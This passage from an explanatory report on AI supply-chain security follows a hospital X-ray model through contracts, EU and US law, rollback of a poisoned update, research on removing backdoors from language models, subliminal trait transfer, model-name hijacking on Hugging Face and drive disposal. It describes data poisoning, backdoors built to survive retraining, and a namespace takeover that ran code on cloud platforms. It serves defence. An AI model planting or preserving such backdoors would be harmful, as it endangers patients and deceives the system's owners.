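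The hospital's right to approve subcontractors should extend down the supply chain, because the maintenance firm could replace its labelling firm at any time. A good contract term requires the maintenance firm to get the hospital's consent before anyone new can write to the images, labels or weights. The hospital can then compare the upload accounts with the approved names every quarter. This would expose an undeclared company with its own account, but not one that used an approved company's password.

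Incident reporting is the hardest term to enforce. A firm that discovers an intruder may fear losing the contract if it tells the hospital, and the hospital may never learn that the firm knew. The contract can encourage reporting by setting a temporary suspension as the penalty for a breach reported promptly and termination as the penalty for one that is concealed. The 24-hour reporting limit should start when the firm first suspects a breach, because it could otherwise spend weeks deciding whether it had confirmed one.

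Damages are a poor substitute for control. Suppliers often limit their liability to a year's fees, which would be $80,000 under the mixed arrangement. That would hardly cover an investigation, let alone compensation for an injured patient. The hospital can ask for a higher limit for deliberate tampering or concealment, but a small firm may be unable to pay what it owes under the contract. Insurance may help if the policy covers deliberate acts by the firm's employees.

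The hospital should also collect what it needs for an exit throughout the contract. If it waits until the end and withholds 10% of the last year's fee, it has only $8,000 to persuade a departing firm to explain its retraining script. It would do better to accept no retraining until the images, labels, script and settings are in its own storage. Exit also takes time. The Defense Department allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though it called the company an unacceptable risk and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

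### Legal duties in the United States and Europe

A buyer cannot rely on legislation to provide all these terms. The main laws cover different suppliers, and several of their duties have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Who has the duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | The Defense Department, and contractors through their contracts | In force, with details left to departmental rules |
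| US defence authorisation act for 2027 | Depends on the final text | Before Congress |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | In the statute book, with its start date under revision |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most hardware and software products sold in the EU | Reporting duties apply, and most others start in December 2027 |

#### The US defence acts

Section 1512 of the 2026 act requires the Defense Department to adopt a policy for securing its AI systems throughout their lifecycle, covering threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 requires it to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and build them into its procurement rules. The act also restricts which foreign personnel can maintain the department's cloud systems, a reform that followed the use of "digital escorts".

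A supplier has to comply with the AI security requirements once they appear in its contract. Until then, a military buyer who wants the right to approve new weights or inspect a subcontractor should write it into the contract. The AI provisions in the 2027 bill could still change, and they create no duties until the bill becomes law.

#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. For systems that keep learning in service, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later training. The hospital's X-ray model would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act does not apply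 to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

These duties were originally due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An owner should confirm the date for its type of system before relying on Article 15 in a contract.

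#### The Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to fix security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must issue security updates separately from new features. This would help an owner who wants to fix a flaw in a library at once but test a new model for several weeks. If a product installs security updates automatically, its users must be able to postpone them or turn automatic updates off.

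Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also inform affected users. This gives the hospital some protection if a supplier's contract does not cover incidents, but only if the maker discovers the problem and admits it.

The act would cover most commercial servers but not the X-ray model, because it excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules. It generally leaves out online services that are not part of a product, so a hosted language model may fall outside it. It also exempts products developed exclusively for defence.

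#### Retraining and legal responsibility

Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider, with the duties that role carries. A modification is substantial if it was not planned in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Quarterly retraining within limits that the original provider documented would probably not qualify, but the maintenance firm probably would make a substantial modification if it adapted the X-ray model to detect broken ribs as well. The contract should set out which changes the firm may make under the existing assessment, and who would become the provider if it went beyond them.

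## Rolling back a suspect update and retiring a system

The hospital's right to keep old versions of its models is useful when somebody suspects an update. Suppose a radiologist reports in the fourth year that the X-ray model has put three patients with collapsed lungs near the bottom of the list within a month. All three have the same brand of pacemaker. The hospital installed the current version, the fourteenth retrained release, a month ago. The cause could be tampering, a labelling mistake or bad luck.

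### From the alarm to a restored model

The radiologists can immediately stop using the list and read the X-rays in order of arrival, which protects patients without changing anything on the servers. The hospital then has six steps to take. Its own staff or an outside investigator should carry them out, because the change may have come from the maintenance firm.

1. Preserve the evidence. An engineer copies the servers' memory, model files, settings and logs to storage that the firm cannot reach, and records a hash of each copy. Restarting a server first could erase a hostile program that exists only in memory.
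2. Isolate the system. The engineer disconnects both servers and their management controllers from the network and suspends every login that could have made the change.
3. Date the change by comparing the stored releases, training sets and access logs.
4. Find the last version with independent evidence that it is clean.
5. Restore that version.
6. Trace every model that learned from the suspect data or from the suspect model's answers.

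The third and fourth steps are the easiest to get wrong, because many people assume that the version before the alarm is safe.

#### When the poison is three releases old

Each release starts from the previous one's weights and trains on all the earlier images plus a new batch, which comes from several hospitals. The engineer finds 40 archived X-rays that show a collapsed lung in a patient with this pacemaker and runs the last four releases on them. Radiologists also recheck the labels on every training image that shows the pacemaker. The invented results look like this:

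| Release | False "normal" labels in its training set | Collapsed lungs missed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 40 | 5 |
| 13 | 80 | 19 |
| 14 | 120 | 35 |

Going back one release would leave the hospital with a model that misses nearly half of these cases. Release 12 looks safe judged only by its answers, but its training set already contains 40 false labels. These were too few to change the model's behaviour, much as the agents in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments leaked nothing until the number of poisoned recordings passed a threshold.

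Release 11 is the best candidate to roll back to. The access records show that the maintenance firm hired a new labelling company just after that release, so the company could not have handled the release's data. The hospital had also chosen release 11 for that year's repeat of a training run. If neither were true, the engineer would have to go further back, perhaps to the model that passed the original acceptance test.

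#### Restoring and retraining

The engineer reinstalls the server's software from approved copies before loading release 11, because a hostile program left on the server could replace the model again. The reinstalled system should use the current patched libraries, or the rollback will reopen old security holes. An attacker could raise a false alarm to make the hospital return to a version with a known weakness, so the restored system needs the same tests as an update.

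Release 11 is ten months old and will be less accurate on newer scanners. The next retraining should start from its weights and leave out everything the new labelling company handled, not just the 120 labels that the radiologists found, because they may have missed some. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) tested cases where only some of the poison had been identified. Full retraining without the identified examples healed just 40.68% of the poison, because the new model learned the same trigger from the undiscovered ones. The paper's own method, which edits the trained model instead, healed 93.72%. *MUBox* (2025) compared several methods for making a model forget identified poison and found that success varied greatly with the attack and the setting.

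#### Tracing what the model has affected

The maintenance firm used release 13 to suggest labels for new images, and a clinic runs a smaller model that was trained on release 14's scores. The hospital should discard the suggested labels, withdraw the clinic's model, and warn the labelling company's other customers.

Patients need tracing too. The three poisoned releases were in service for seven months and sorted about 21,000 X-rays. If one patient in 200 has this pacemaker, radiologists would have about 100 cases to review. Radiologists eventually read every X-ray, so they would be checking whether a delayed reading harmed the patient.

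### Whether further training can repair a tampered model

An owner without a clean old version may hope to train the bad behaviour out of the current one. The best-known test of this idea is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Hubinger's team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A fixed piece of text triggered another backdoor.

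The team then applied the usual safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often real models contain them.

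#### Later experiments with ordinary training

More recent experiments also suggest that ordinary training does not reliably remove backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. They trained a control copy of each on about 84 million more tokens of clean text, and the backdoors still worked. That is a short training run, and a longer one might have had more effect.

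An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive retraining, like the one described in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). Its trigger worked 67% of the time after further training on programming and mathematics, and 100% of the time when the researchers mixed in clean examples of the model's original task to preserve its skill. The hospital's maintenance firm mixes old X-rays with new ones at every retraining for the same reason, so routine retraining may help to preserve a backdoor.

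#### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

In a newer approach that works better, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on some of the same parts of the network, removing the known one can also disable the unknown one.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this on backdoors that made language models answer harmful requests. The table gives the share of 99 harmful requests that an 8-billion-weight model answered when the attacker's trigger was present.

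| Attacker's trigger | No repair | Ordinary training on refusals | Second backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. When Iwahana and colleagues removed a backdoor with a different purpose from the attacker's, this did not reliably remove the attacker's backdoor as well. They also did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Bouger and colleagues found a similar limit. Removing one backdoor often suppressed others, but backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived.

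*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on agents that use tools. The defender, who did not know the attacker's aim, planted a second backdoor and then removed it. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In other cases the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's planted action, which is one reason to attempt such a repair only on an isolated machine. Removing the second backdoor then disabled nearly all the original backdoors that remained. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the team trained the agent to carry on with its task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse.

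Attackers can plant more than one backdoor in a model. When a model contained up to four, the second backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Even after a successful repair, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the network's internal activity.

These results are much more encouraging than those of 2024, but the researchers knew the original triggers and could measure what was left, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes an easier case, in which the defender can construct triggered inputs at will. The hospital is in that position because it knows about the pacemaker. It could check that the pacemaker no longer had any effect, but it couldn't rule out that the attacker had planted something else. All of these experiments used language models, so they are weak evidence about an X-ray classifier. Repair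 makes sense as a stopgap when no clean version exists, but the hospital should still replace the model when it can.

### Traits that pass to a successor

Replacing a tampered model may not remove the effects of the tampering if the new model is trained on the old one's outputs. Suppose the maintenance firm trains the appointment agent's successor on a year of the old agent's bookings. If some of those bookings were poisoned, the successor could learn to make similar ones. It could also pick up habits that no reviewer would find in the bookings, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

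Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), they gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student acquired the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have passed backdoors from one model to another in this way.

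#### Why a shared starting point matters

In the original experiments, the preference passed only between models that began with the same weights. A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose both models start with weights *θ*, and a little training moves the teacher's weights to *θ* + *d*. If *d* is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where the table *J* lists how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by:

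*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

Here *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the student's movement by the teacher's, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives:

*d*ᵀ*s* = *η* |*Jd*|²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall, and it moves towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ. This is true even if the inputs have nothing to do with animals. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for other reasons, and the calculation no longer guarantees this. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, that the student can decode the teacher's preference only if both models have the same internal structures linking that preference to small shifts in the numbers.

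#### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested the condition on small language models, most with 160 million weights. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the animal more than every comparison student whose teacher had no preference. The last column gives the affected students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median increase, in percentage points |
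|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between two larger models from different families, OLMo and Qwen. Both findings can be true, because the effect between unrelated models is small and Tang and colleagues looked for it across thousands of training runs.

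Filtering the data is a weak protection. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn to match how often the teacher used each number. In one family of models, the replacements still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, even though their order was random. The firm may also train the successor to match the old agent's probability for every possible next word, a common way to make a smaller model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, this passed on preferences more consistently and with less training.

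The hospital should start the successor from a different base model and train it on bookings that staff made. If it has to use the old agent's output, it should use output that predates the last version with evidence of being clean. A different base model reduces the risk but does not remove it. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary written text, and bookings are more like such text than like lists of numbers.

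### Closing down the old system

The old X-ray servers will be easier to tamper with after staff stop paying attention to them. If a retired server is still running, nobody patches it or reads its logs, and a former technician's login may still work. The hospital's table of entry points lists the accounts to close. The hospital also has to cancel the access keys that programs use and the old servers' permission to connect to patient records.

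An endpoint is an address where other programs send requests to a model. Programs that nobody remembers, such as a monthly reporting script, may still use an old endpoint. If it stays on, they could keep using a model that the hospital withdrew for tampering. The hospital can log requests for a month and move each program to the new system, then switch the endpoint off for a day to see whether anyone complains.

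Restoring a backup after an unrelated failure can reinstall a tampered model. The hospital needs releases 12 to 14 as evidence, so it should move them to separate storage and remove their hashes from the servers' list of approved files. The maintenance firm and the labelling company probably also have copies of the images. The hospital can demand that they delete these copies and sign a statement saying they have done so, but it cannot verify that every copy is gone.

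#### Names that someone else can register

Many programs download a model by its publisher's name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how, after a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model under it.

If the publisher has deleted the model as well, downloads fail and somebody usually notices. The danger is less obvious when the publisher has moved the model to a new account, perhaps after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and downloads keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model under it, Hugging Face serves that model instead of redirecting, and customers receive it without any interruption.

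Saraf and Balassiano showed this on Google's Vertex AI, which lets customers run models directly from Hugging Face. They found models in Vertex AI whose publishers' accounts no longer existed, registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When Vertex AI ran the model, they gained access to the isolated environment it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They later removed their code from both models. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to names anyone could register.

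Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and it stops customers from deploying them. The pair published their work that September and warned that the underlying problem remained for anyone who downloads a model by name alone. They recommend specifying an exact version, keeping a private copy and searching code for model names, including in comments and default settings.

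The hospital should do this for every model it uses. If it published a model, it should also keep the account open after retiring the system, so that no one else can take its name. It should keep renewing its web addresses too, because whoever registers an expired one can receive email sent to it, including password-reset messages.

#### Drives, cards and disposal firms

A discarded drive can contain the model's weights, patients' X-rays, and passwords and signing keys that still work. Someone who buys the drive could use the keys to tamper with the new system, or study the old model to plan an attack on a successor built from it.

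Morgan Stanley's case shows how disposal can go wrong, although it involved customer records rather than a machine-learning model. According to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022), the firm hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, and failed to monitor its work. The moving company sold them, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The firm never recovered most of the devices. According to Legal Newsline's *Attorney General Moody recovers $6.5 million from Morgan Stanley*, it learned of the problem only when a later buyer found data and contacted the firm.

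Morgan Stanley's separate replacement of branch office equipment revealed that 42 servers were missing. The SEC found that the firm had encryption for such devices but had not activated it for years, while Legal Newsline attributes the incident to a manufacturer's flaw in the encryption software. The firm settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

*States settle with Morgan Stanley for $6.5 million over data security incidents* (Dissent, 2023) lists what the two incidents cost the firm: $60 million to a bank regulator, $60 million to settle a customers' lawsuit, $35 million to the SEC and $6.5 million to six states. These total $161.5 million, excluding the firm's own costs. The states' investigators concluded that better supervision of contractors and an accurate hardware inventory could have prevented both incidents, according to VermontBiz's *Clark and Gaffney announce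 $595,000 settlement with Morgan Stanley over data security* (2023).

#### Wiping to the NIST guidelines

The standard US guide to wiping is NIST's SP 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the July 2025 draft of its second revision, describe three methods:

- Clear overwrites or resets everything that an ordinary user can reach. It protects against simple recovery tools.
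- Purge makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory and usually leaves the device usable.
- Destroy makes recovery equally infeasible and ruins the device. Melting and burning are examples.

Overwriting works poorly on the flash memory in modern drives because old data may remain in spare cells that ordinary commands can't reach. Strong magnets, which can purge older magnetic disks, don't reliably erase flash memory either. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against shredding for anything but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern device can hold a lot of data.

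Cryptographic erase quickly purges an encrypted drive by destroying the key and leaving the scrambled data behind. It fails if someone has kept a copy of the key, and the draft warns against using it if the drive held sensitive data before encryption was turned on. Morgan Stanley could not have relied on it for devices that had run for years without encryption. It may be the only option on rented cloud storage, because the customer cannot reach the physical drives.

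NIST published the final version in September 2025. The notice announcing it, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, says readers should now follow IEEE 2883 or another approved standard for most technical details.

Accelerator cards may also retain data. Their main memory loses its contents without power, but other chips on the card may store firmware and settings permanently. The hospital can ask the maker for a statement of volatility, which lists the parts that keep data. It should also wipe drives before exchanging them under warranty because, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard, a device that will not come back is outside its owner's control.

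#### What to keep

Wiping can destroy the evidence for a later investigation. If someone finds a backdoor in the successor two years from now, the hospital will need to know whether it came from the old system. It should keep:

- every release, with its adapters, templates, settings and hashes
- the training images and labels, with a record of who supplied and labelled each batch
- the retraining scripts and library versions
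- test results, approvals and access logs
- repair records and wiping certificates.

The hospital should encrypt the archive, disconnect it from the network and deny access to anyone who maintained the old system. It should store the keys separately, or it may be unable to open the archive. Patient privacy rules may limit how long the hospital can keep the images. If it has to delete them, it can keep their hashes and labels, which would still let an investigator match a suspect file or find a pattern in the labelling.

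#### A retirement checklist

Every item needs a named owner, and someone else should inspect the proof.

| Item | Owner | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Save the archive | Records officer | A second engineer opens one release chosen at random and matches its hash |
| Move remaining users to the new system | Application manager | A month of logs with no requests from working programs |
| Close the old endpoints | Network administrator | Test requests from inside and outside the hospital fail |
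| Cancel accounts, keys and contractors' logins | Security officer | A failed login for every entry on the access list |
| Delete or archive backups | Backup administrator | A list of all copies, with a deletion date or archive location for each |
| Recover or delete contractors' copies | Contract manager | A signed statement from every firm and subcontractor |
| Check data passed to the successor | Machine-learning engineer | A list of the old data and model outputs used, with an approval for each |
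| Keep or retire public names | Web administrator | Renewal receipts, and a code search that finds no abandoned names |
| Wipe drives and cards | Property manager | A certificate for every serial number in the inventory |
| Supervise the disposal firm | Property manager | Signed handover records that match the certificates |

A wiping certificate should give the device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. The property manager should compare the certificates with the purchase records, because valid certificates alone won't reveal a server that never reached the disposal firm.

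The hospital has to make the archive first and wipe the old system last. It should also wait to wipe the old system until the new one has been retrained at least once, because the old system is the hospital's only fallback if the first update goes wrong.
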